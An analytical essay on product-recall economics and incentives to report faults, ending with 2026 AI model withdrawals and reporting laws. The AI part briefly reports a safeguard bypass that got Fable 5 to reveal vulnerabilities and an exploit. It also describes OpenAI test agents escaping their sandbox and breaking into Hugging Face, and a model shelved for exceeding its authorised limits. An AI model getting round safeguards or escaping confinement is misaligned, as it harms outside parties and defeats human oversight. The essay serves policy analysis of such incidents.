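The CPSC now says it will review every recall, including Fast Track ones, for late reporting. LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) describes this as a real change, since Fast Track recalls used to get a lighter investigation. The policy should encourage a firm that has just found a fault to report it promptly, but it may discourage a firm that is already late from coming forward. If a late firm faces a $10 million recall and now also expects a 50% chance of a $10 million fine, its expected cost of reporting rises from $10 million to $15 million.

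The agency has continued to seek large penalties, including $14.15 million in January 2026 from a chemical manufacturer that had not reported bacterial contamination in its cleaning products. Its operating plan for 2026 gives priority to repeat offenders, firms that break their recall commitments and firms that knowingly distribute hazardous products, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan*. The agency also plans to issue more unilateral warnings, which it uses when a firm won't act. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counts ten deaths and 31 injuries in cases from 2024 where the company would not agree to a recall.

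But fewer people now do this work. Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports that the agency's budget request for 2026 covers 459 full-time staff, down from about 545 in 2024. President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025. One of the two Republicans resigned that August, after both had voted to give nearly all the commission's powers to the chairman, Peter Feldman. By April 2026, no court had ruled on whether this transfer of powers was lawful, so a firm facing a large penalty might challenge it in court. GAO also found that the agency did not follow its own procedures for prioritizing the most dangerous new cases.

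Recalls nonetheless rose by nearly 93 per cent from 2021 to 2025, and unilateral warnings by over 700 per cent, according to LexBlog. The agency issued 376 recalls and warnings in less than nine months of 2025, compared with 369 in all of 2024 (CPSC, 2025). As with livestock disease, a higher count doesn't show that firms are reporting more readily, and the growth in unilateral warnings suggests that at least some of the increase comes from officials.

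### How lawsuits can delay a recall

Lawsuits should encourage recalls, because a firm that leaves a dangerous product on sale must pay for more injuries. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that lawsuits can also discourage recalls. A recall alerts people who bought the product, and juries may treat it as a confession. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before it withdrew the drug in 2001, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. The evidence of harm that led to the recall would have produced some of those lawsuits anyway, so the figure overstates the recall's effect.

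A numerical example illustrates Ben-Shahar's argument. A company believes there is a one in two chance that its drug causes heart attacks. Continued sales would bring in 30. If the drug is harmful, new users will suffer heart attacks costing 100, of which the drug causes 80. The expected harm from continued sales is therefore 40, which is more than they would bring in, so the company ought to withdraw the drug. But it has already sold twice as much as it would sell in the future. If it keeps quiet, it expects to pay only for the heart attacks that the drug caused. If it recalls the drug, every past user who had a heart attack will sue and win, whether or not the drug caused it.

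| | Keep selling | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30 | 0 |
| Expected damages to future users | 40 | 0 |
| Expected damages to past users | 80 | 100 |
| Result | −90 | −100 |

The company does better by keeping the drug on sale. Without the extra lawsuits, a recall would cost it only 80, and it would withdraw the drug. The problem grows with time, because a firm that misses its first chance to come forward will pay more to do so at the next. The company would still choose the recall if past sales were half as large as future ones, but not once the two are equal.

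Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier damages would make the delay worse. In his own model, this is true only of products whose past sales are more than four times their future sales. Doubling all the damages in the example changes the results to −210 for continued sales and −200 for a recall, so the company would now withdraw the drug. With past sales at five times future sales, doubling the damages raises the advantage of silence from 40 to 50.

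Ben-Shahar's preferred remedy is to reduce what a firm owes after a recall. In his drug example, the right reduction would be 20 per cent, but a court could work that out only if it knew what share of heart attacks the drug had caused. A more practical option is Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which stops plaintiffs from using later safety measures to prove that a product was defective, though it can't stop a recall notice from alerting victims and their lawyers. Ben-Shahar also considers exempting the firm from liability for sales made before the danger emerged, if a federal agency had approved the product. All of these make recalls cheaper for the firm at the expense of people it may have injured, whereas taxpayers would pay for an indemnity.

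Lost reputation can have the same effect as lawsuits. Jovanovic estimates in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* that reputation accounts for 8.3 per cent of a firm's value, and that a recall lowers the firm's value and the price of its products until the firm gradually recovers. The ideal policy in that model is a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy, which is almost the opposite of compensation for withdrawal. This policy makes sense for encouraging care when a defect always leads to a recall, but the tax would give a firm that can hide a defect another reason to do so.

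### When the regulator has to look

If liability is too weak to make firms careful, the threat of a forced recall can provide some of the missing incentive. Marino (1997), in *A Model of Product Recalls with Asymmetric Information*, studies a firm that knows better than the regulator how safe it can make its product and expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes. The regulator designs a recall procedure to account for this.

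In an invented example, a precaution costs 10 and prevents harm of 15. If the firm would pay for only 60 per cent of that harm, the precaution saves it 9, so it won't take it. If going without the precaution also carries a one-in-ten chance that an audit will lead to a compulsory recall costing 20, the precaution saves the firm 11 and is worth taking. The threat of recall works before anyone has found a fault, which is why Marino calls recall a blend of regulation before and after the event. The threat depends on audits that catch unsafe products reasonably often, and Marino's model is about careful design rather than getting firms to volunteer what they know.

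### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Firms can report only the failures they know about, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to disclose bad test results makes testing less attractive to them.

Suppose customers value a product at anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and it costs nothing to make. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to do harm of 40 to each user. If customers know it is harmless, the firm's best price is 50, half of them buy, and the firm earns 25 per potential customer. If they know it is harmful, the firm earns 9. If nobody knows, customers allow for an average harm of 20 and the firm earns 16.

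With mandatory disclosure, a firm earns an average of 17 if it tests its product and 16 if it doesn't, so it will pay no more than 1 for the test. If the firm may withhold a bad result, it earns 25 when it publishes a good one and up to 16 when it stays silent, because customers can't tell whether it ran the test. The test is then worth at least 4.5 to the firm. If the test costs 3, the firm will run it only if it may withhold a bad result.

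Voluntary disclosure therefore leads firms to test more but lets them hide bad news. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the additional good news outweighs the bad news that customers never hear. This holds if firms are not liable for harm, or are liable only for carelessness. If firms always had to compensate users in full, customers would have no reason to consider the risk before buying, and the two rules would have the same result.

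A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring the tests, but it has to know which ones to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last.

This is less of a problem under section 15(b) than in the model, because firms get much of the information without testing. Shimano, for example, learned from warranty returns that its cranksets were separating. The duty is more likely to discourage firms from investigating slow or subtle harms that customers would not connect with the product, such as an increased risk of cancer from a chemical.

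### Recall insurance

Insurance is the nearest private equivalent to public compensation. A recall policy can cover the cost of notifying customers and of collecting and destroying the product, and sometimes lost profit. The policy's effect on reporting depends heavily on its terms.

In the earlier example, a recall cost $10 million today or $12 million later, a year's silence earned $5 million, and the chance of exposure was 50 per cent. Without insurance, reporting cost the firm less than silence only if the fine exceeded $18 million. An insurance policy lowers that threshold. With a deductible of $2 million, the part of the loss the firm must bear itself, the threshold is $12 million if the insurer pays for early and late recalls alike. It falls to $2 million if a notice clause lets the insurer refuse to pay when the firm delays. A notice clause is a form of conditional payment, like the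 24-hour rule for London cows in 1714.

The deductible also gives the firm some reason to prevent faults, because the firm still loses $2 million if one occurs. Raising the deductible strengthens this incentive but weakens the incentive to report faults, as in Fraser's model.

Exclusions in recall insurance can encourage or discourage reporting. If an insurer won't cover faults the firm knew about before the policy began, the firm has a good reason to report a suspicion before its current policy expires. But a firm that is about to buy cover has a reason not to run tests first. If a policy pays only when a product has caused or would cause injury, a firm with an ambiguous test result may wait for better evidence, since a recall that turned out to be unnecessary might not be covered.

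### Getting the product back from its users

A report does little good if people keep using the product. In most recalls, the maker has to persuade users to give it up. How many do so is a separate question from how soon the maker reported the failure.

*Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) describes two recalls with very different results. In 2000, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned from two customers that they couldn't turn off the gas on their portable grills, though nobody had been hurt. It traced the nearly 1,000 buyers through credit card records, offered each a refund of the $200 price and a $50 gift certificate, and got back all but two of the grills. BernzOMatic began to recall its gas heaters in 1987, after carbon monoxide from them had killed almost 40 people. It offered $250 for a heater that had cost $35, yet an estimated 7,000 of the 40,000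 heaters remained in use, probably because it is hard to find people who bought a cheap heater years ago.

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone and Volkswagen's diesel cars show how owners' own interests affect whether they return a recalled product. After batteries in the phones caught fire in 2016, Samsung offered refunds or exchanges, and later sent out software to stop the remaining phones from charging. By January 2017, it said it had recovered about 96 per cent of the phones. A refund was attractive to someone who might get burnt and whose phone would soon be useless. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, drove well while emitting illegal amounts of pollution, and most of the harm fell on other people. Its 2016 settlement in the US therefore offered owners what their cars had been worth before the scandal, plus a cash payment, and set a target of removing or repairing 85 per cent of the cars. Neither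 case shows that refunds lead makers to report failures, since the fires were public and regulators had already exposed Volkswagen.

Spier's model explains why a maker left to itself will offer users too little. The maker is fully liable for injuries and learns of a danger after selling the product. Suppose each unit left in use causes expected harm of 60, and owners value keeping theirs at anything from 20 to 120, spread evenly. The 40 per cent of owners who value it at less than 60 should give it up. The maker minimises its total cost by offering 40, which only 20 per cent accept. It could get more units back by offering more, but it would then have to pay the higher price even to owners who would have accepted 40.

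The maker will also run too few buy-backs. If it pays 40 per unit and a fifth of owners sell, it avoids liability of 60 on each unit it buys, for a net saving of 4 averaged over all owners. Society gains 6 per owner, because those who sell value the product at less than 40 and so gain too. If tracing and contacting owners costs 5 each, the maker won't run the buy-back, even though society would benefit.

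Requiring a better refund would not solve this alone. With a refund of 60, exactly the right owners would return the product, but the maker would save nothing and have no reason to start a recall. A generous refund encourages owners to return the product but gives the maker a reason to stay silent, unless a separate penalty forces it to report. This fits evidence on car recalls from Rupp and Taylor, cited by Spier, in which manufacturers were more likely to initiate the cheaper recalls and the government the larger ones.

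Spier's solution is a duty to warn. The maker is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost, and owners who were warned bear their own losses. In the example, owners who value the product at less than 60 would stop using it, a gain of 8 each for a cost of 5. But a court would need to know the risk, the value of the product to its users and the cost of reaching them, which Spier admits is a lot to ask. In *Product Recall and Liability*, Hua (2011) considers a similar rule, under which a firm that recalls its product is no longer liable for later injuries. More users then return the product. If a recall does not change the firm's liability, the firm may recall too rarely or pay users too little for the trouble of returning the product.

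Recalls, too, weaken prevention, because a maker that can limit the damage later has less reason to design a safe product at the start. In Spier's model, the maker spends most on safety when it has no liability, less under full liability and least under the duty to warn. This order depends on buyers seeing how safe the product is before they pay. Without liability, they know that nobody will warn them later, so they will pay more for a safer design. If buyers can't judge the product's safety, the duty to warn gives the maker little reason to prevent faults, and full liability may work better.

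## What happens now when an AI model is withdrawn?

The developer of a leading AI model can usually withdraw it from everyone within hours because customers don't have their own copy, whereas a maker of gas heaters has to find its customers before it can get the product back. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the program on data. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, and they lose access as soon as the developer switches the model off.

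Some developers publish a model's weights instead. Anyone can then copy them and run the model, so a recall would have to reach every copy, and nobody knows how many there are.

When O'Brien, Ee and Williams published *Deployment corrections* in 2023, there was very little public work on what to do after a model's release. The paper lists 20 measures for hosted models, which fall roughly into three kinds.

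| Measure | What the developer does | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting use | Blocks some users, limits the number of requests, filters answers or bars risky uses | Yes |
| Switching off access | Takes the model off the market but keeps the weights | Yes |
| Deleting weights | Destroys the model | Only by training it again |

Restricting an AI model or shutting it down is like banning livestock movements or quarantining a farm during a disease outbreak, and only deleting it is like a cull. This matters for compensation because most livestock schemes pay for animals that officials destroy but not for the weeks a farm spends in quarantine.

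O'Brien and colleagues thought a shutdown would be especially hard on a developer because it can break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor, and a cautious company may fall behind a careless one. They suggested regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to make it easier to decide on a shutdown. Two early shutdowns were simpler because they happened before many people had built anything on the models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days.

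### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new Claude model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous.

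Three days later, at 5.21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user's access to both. Its older models stayed available.

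An order to restrict use led to a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out that restricting particular users requires knowing who they are, which is harder when people reach a model through another company's product. If Anthropic had already verified its customers' nationality, it could perhaps have kept serving many Americans.

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The department relied on export controls, which normally govern goods and technology leaving a country. The National Law Review describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced models) on national security grounds.

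### A fault that both sides accepted

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They used this method to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic agreed that the bypass worked but denied that it was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

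The company objected to the standard as well. It thinks no developer can yet block every bypass, so treating one narrow bypass as grounds for a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had a strong incentive to find the fault minor. It is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the repair. The government's reasoning is harder to assess. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the government may have feared that a group linked to China could reach Mythos through the bypass, but notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

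Among the triggers for livestock and crops, a confirmed failure left owners the least to dispute, but it may leave much more to dispute when the product is an AI model. A second test can help settle whether a cow has foot-and-mouth. In the dispute over the AI model, both sides accepted the test result but disagreed about how much danger it implied, so repeating the test would not have helped.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs and how easily someone could find the technique. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the bypass in the Amazon report would probably have scored low on the first of these. A government might still want someone other than the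 developer to do the scoring.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unwilling to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily when the government asked, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the government ordered the withdrawal, the company complied the same day and sent senior executives to negotiate. No payment was offered, which under the contest rule gives an owner its strongest reason to sue, but talks must have looked like the faster way back to market.

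On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) notes that his letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This order makes sense if the government cared most about who was using the model, since it could check a list of about a hundred organisations but not the public.

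The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after nearly three weeks off the market. It had been available for three days before it was withdrawn.

According to The Next Web, Lutnick's conditions were that Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help to develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic lists its commitments more fully:

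- government testers get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- the company tells officials quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
- it supplies staff and computing power for joint research;
- it works with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the classifier has increased the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary coding.

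Livestock schemes make payment conditional on reporting. Here, the government made the product's return conditional on future reporting, and the developer bore the cost. Anthropic now has a reason to report the next bypass, since it presumably wants to avoid another sudden order. But other developers may conclude that if officials learn of a fault, their best product could be off the market within hours. OpenAI faced a milder restriction when, at the government's request, it initially limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

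### The customers who lost access

Legion, an American start-up that makes software for litigation lawyers, sued the government less than two weeks after the shutdown. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order covered them directly. Business Standard reports that the company named Lutnick among the defendants and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion said it had lost the tool central to its development work and could never catch up in such a fast-moving field.

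That is a strong claim about a product that had been on sale for three days. Legion could still use Anthropic's older models, which it had presumably relied on the week before. But The National Law Review notes that some companies' systems switch to the newest model automatically, so customers may come to depend on a new model much faster than the examples of Tay and Galactica suggest.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, so a court had little left to suspend. A claim for money would have been hard to fit into any of the schemes for animals or trees. Florida's homeowners owned the trees that the state cut down, so they could sue, but Legion owned no copy of Fable 5. It had lost a service and some time against its competitors, and most schemes leave out consequential losses of this kind.

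Neither of Anthropic's posts about the episode mentions refunds for customers or payments by the government. The company apologised for the disruption. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers to most plans could use it for up to half of their weekly limits until 7 July, and through usage credits after that. Anthropic did not describe this access as compensation.

Customers may have little claim to compensation from a developer in future either. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write the right to restrict or withdraw a model into their contracts. Such terms make it easier for developers to act quickly in an emergency, but they leave the loss with customers, who can do nothing to prevent the fault. Customers can limit the loss by keeping a second model ready.

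### Holding a model back before release

Developers seem more willing to hold back a model that nobody is using yet. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect models already on sale. Reports differ on what else the company held back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve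 safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) says only that the company postponed some product launches.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to protect its weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

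These decisions were much easier than withdrawing Fable 5 would have been. No customer lost a working product, and each company could choose its own dates and still hope to sell the model later. We can also learn little from them about reporting. OpenAI found a fault and Anthropic said there wasn't one, but in both cases the company itself decided how serious the problem was and what to do about it. A developer that ran the same tests, disliked the results and released its model anyway would not appear in the news.

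### What a withdrawal costs the developer

Amodei called the delays "costly", but the press reports give no figure. He said six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a developer's three-month lead in half.

The largest known cost continues whether or not a model is on sale. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. The article argues for postponing the company's stock market listing, and its figures are second-hand. If they are right and the payments are evenly spread, about $41 billion a year is fixed, or nearly $5 billion in any six weeks.

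The article concludes that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. They probably do, but the loss from a six-week pause is the difference between what the computers would have earned and what they earn instead, not $5 billion. Computers that aren't training a new model can answer customers' questions with an old one, or run safety tests. After the June order, for example, Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4.8 to people who had wanted Fable 5. If a fault affected all of a developer's models at once, the developer would owe the full amount while earning almost nothing, rather like the London cow-keepers of 1714 after their cows had died.

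The share price is no better as a measure of what the delay cost. Anthropic listed on 19 November and was worth $2 trillion at its first-day peak, according to Scripps News, but about $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the delay. The fall came before the announcement, so the delay can hardly have caused it.

None of these costs is the value of a destroyed product. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights throughout the three-week shutdown, so a scheme that followed the usual livestock rules would have paid it nothing.

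### What developers have to report

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that all three laws define the term identically. The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

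The fourth requires no injury, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard these conditions are to apply. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack when built on two of its models. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five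 days later that its models were responsible.

New York's act does not take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq, but the definition is the same in all three states. Arnold and Llerena take its conditions in turn:

- **Deception.** The agents got round the limits of the test, which could count as deceiving OpenAI. They may also have just used every available means of solving the task, and the public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
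- **The evaluation.** OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, but only in a controlled environment. It had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition is arguably met.
- **Catastrophic risk.** Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. This is the hardest condition to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm a little.

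A duty to report is weak when it depends on several uncertain conditions all being met. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 per cent chance that it would find the evaluation condition met and a 30 per cent chance that it would find the catastrophic risk condition met. If the three are independent, the chance that the law requires a report is only about 14 per cent.

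American law is stricter about household products such as toasters than about AI. Makers of those products should report when in doubt, whereas a developer in doubt under the AI laws can reasonably argue that it need not report. Arnold and Llerena complain that the conditions for reporting depend on facts that often emerge only after someone has reported the incident and others have investigated it. When the AI laws do require a report, it need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

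OpenAI described the incident voluntarily, but Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and people were bound to ask whose agent it was. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence that developers will voluntarily report faults that only they can see.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure, even if no one has been harmed. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. But they warn that if a company must report only its own risk assessments, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less. The same problem arises in Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing.

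The European Union's AI Act sets a lower bar for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be a death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims. It would still have been debatable whether the Hugging Face breach did serious harm to property. American officials may learn of some incidents from the EU, since the Act allows it to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

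### Powers to recall or delete a model

The AI Act also gives the Commission a power written for withdrawing AI models, which the US government lacked in June 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may first open a dialogue with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments to deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding. The Fable 5 affair ended in much the same way, though no statute set out the steps. Article 93 does not provide for paying the developer.

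American regulators have even required companies to delete models, but because of the data used to build them. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, and required it to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The following year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy any algorithms it had built on data collected from children without their parents' permission and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

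These cases are poor precedents for compensation. The companies had to withdraw their models because they had obtained data unlawfully, even though the models themselves may have been safe. Compensation would have let the companies profit from breaking the law. A developer that obtained its data lawfully and later discovered a dangerous ability in its model would deserve much more sympathy. It would also lose far more by withdrawing the model, because a frontier model costs vastly more to train than a photo app's face recogniser.

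Deletion is also difficult to verify. Officials can confirm a cull by counting the dead cattle, but they have to trust a developer not to keep a copy of its model's weights on a hidden drive.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months after the order against Fable 5, Politico obtained a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

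Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department could not stop the model on its own authority and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. No other federal agency could order a halt either. The strongest order described in press accounts is a suspension, which would let the developer keep the model's weights.

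The June order would almost certainly have failed this test. Anthropic says the bypass exposed abilities that were already widely available, and the department would have had to prove otherwise to a judge before anyone lost access. The developer could presumably have kept selling the model in the meantime. The test would protect customers such as Legion from a sudden shutdown over a minor fault, but it would also slow the response to a major one unless judges could rule within hours.

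The word "imminent" may matter more than the numerical threshold. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of helping someone to kill 10,000 people within the next two years. The expected toll is 500 deaths, ten times the threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm was not imminent.

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill have focused on its thresholds and on who pays the evaluators. Developers could pay them directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. Even with a fixed fee, an evaluator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as the British valuers did in 2001 when farmers could choose them. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would also be writing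 rules for itself. The company told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

The draft would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department and override state rules on the subject. Democrats have largely resisted overriding state AI laws, and in November they won majorities in both houses of Congress. At the start of December, lawmakers were still working on rival bills. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Her new version would expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New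 Congress*, expects more bills in the new Congress but warns that divided government makes it uncertain which will become law.

Amodei now wants regulators to have more power than his company's draft would allow. In his essay of 30 November, he proposed letting them block commercial releases, and even training and internal use, if they judge the risks unacceptable. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, finds this too weak and wants to ban any AI too powerful for humans to control.

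The press accounts of the AEGIS draft mention no payment to a developer or its customers when a judge suspends the developer's model. The only payments the accounts describe are the fees that developers would pay their evaluators.

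## Would compensation make AI developers report failures sooner?

No government seems to have paid a developer for withdrawing an AI model, so any answer has to rely on analogies with farms, pesticides and recalled goods. These analogies are weakest on how much an owner gains by hiding a problem. A sick cow loses much of its value even if the farmer hides the disease, because he has to sell it quickly and it may die before the sale. But a flawed model can keep bringing in revenue for as long as it stays on the market, and most customers may never notice the flaw.

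### A flawed model in Fraser's formulas

Fraser's two conditions can also apply to an AI model. In this invented example, a sound model would earn its developer 100 over the rest of its life, and a developer that hides a dangerous flaw still earns 90. The hidden flaw has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered, in which case the developer pays a penalty equal to the compensation it could have received for reporting it. Precautions cost 10 and cut the chance of a failure by 20 percentage points, as on Fraser's farm.

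The developer will report failures only if the payment is more than 90 / 1.3, or about 69, and a developer that reports will take precautions only if the payment is less than 50. On the farm, payments between 45.5 and 50 met both conditions, but here no payment does. A government that pays 70 gets reports but no precautions, and one that pays 45 gets neither. At 45, the developer hides a failure and keeps 76.5 on average, so the failure costs it only 23.5, and precautions that cost 10 would save it less than 5.

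The next table gives the lowest payment that brings a report for other penalties and other chances of exposure.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the payment | 10% chance of exposure | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 40.9 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 47.4 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 22.5 |

One payment can serve both purposes only if the figure is below 50. If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, this requires a penalty of more than about 2.7 times the payment, or over 133 for a model worth 100. A fine capped at 3 per cent of annual turnover, like the one in the EU's AI Act, could reach 133 only if the developer's turnover were more than 44 times the value of the model.

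The example slightly overstates the benefit of staying silent, because it assumes the developer keeps the whole 90 even if someone exposes the flaw. If exposure comes halfway through the model's life on average and ends its sales, the payment needed falls from 69 to about 59, which is still above 50.

Consequential loss doesn't help either. On the farm, full compensation worked if reporting also cost the farmer 50 to 60 in lost business, because he then had good reason to prevent an outbreak. For the model, with a payment of 100, precautions are worthwhile to the developer only if these other losses exceed 50, but the developer will report only if they are below 40, so no amount of loss meets both conditions.

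However, many flaws can be repaired, and then the developer doesn't lose the model. Anthropic had Fable 5 back on sale in under three weeks. Suppose that a report costs the developer a tenth of what it could still earn, so that it ends up with 81 instead of 90. A fine of just over 30 would then be enough to make it report the failure without compensation. But a developer that keeps 81 after a failure loses only 19, so it won't spend 10 on precautions that have a one-in-five chance of preventing the failure. To make those precautions worthwhile, the government would have to charge it at least 31 for each failure, even one it had reported. In this example, the government should charge the developer for a repairable flaw rather than compensate it.

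### What else differs from farms and recalled goods

The case for compensation is weaker for AI models than for slaughtered cattle because models can be copied. A developer that suspends a model keeps the weights, so it loses time on the market but can sell the model again later. If the government paid for the weights to be deleted, the developer could secretly keep a copy. If the weights were already public, a payment would achieve little.

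A model's commercial lead is also short, so the effect of compensation changes as the model ages. A developer that delays a release for further testing can lose market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer therefore has most to lose by reporting a failure in the first weeks after launch, and compensation would do most to encourage reporting then. Later, a fixed payment could tempt the developer to look for a reason to withdraw the model. If a model's remaining earnings are 100 at launch and fall by 10 each month, they will be 30 after seven months, and a developer offered 70 to withdraw it would gain 40 by finding something wrong with it.

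The public also gets less for its money if competitors catch up quickly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in a 2026 report on slowing AI development that Chinese and openly published models are about eight months behind the leading ones. Restricting a leading American model therefore reduces the risk only temporarily.

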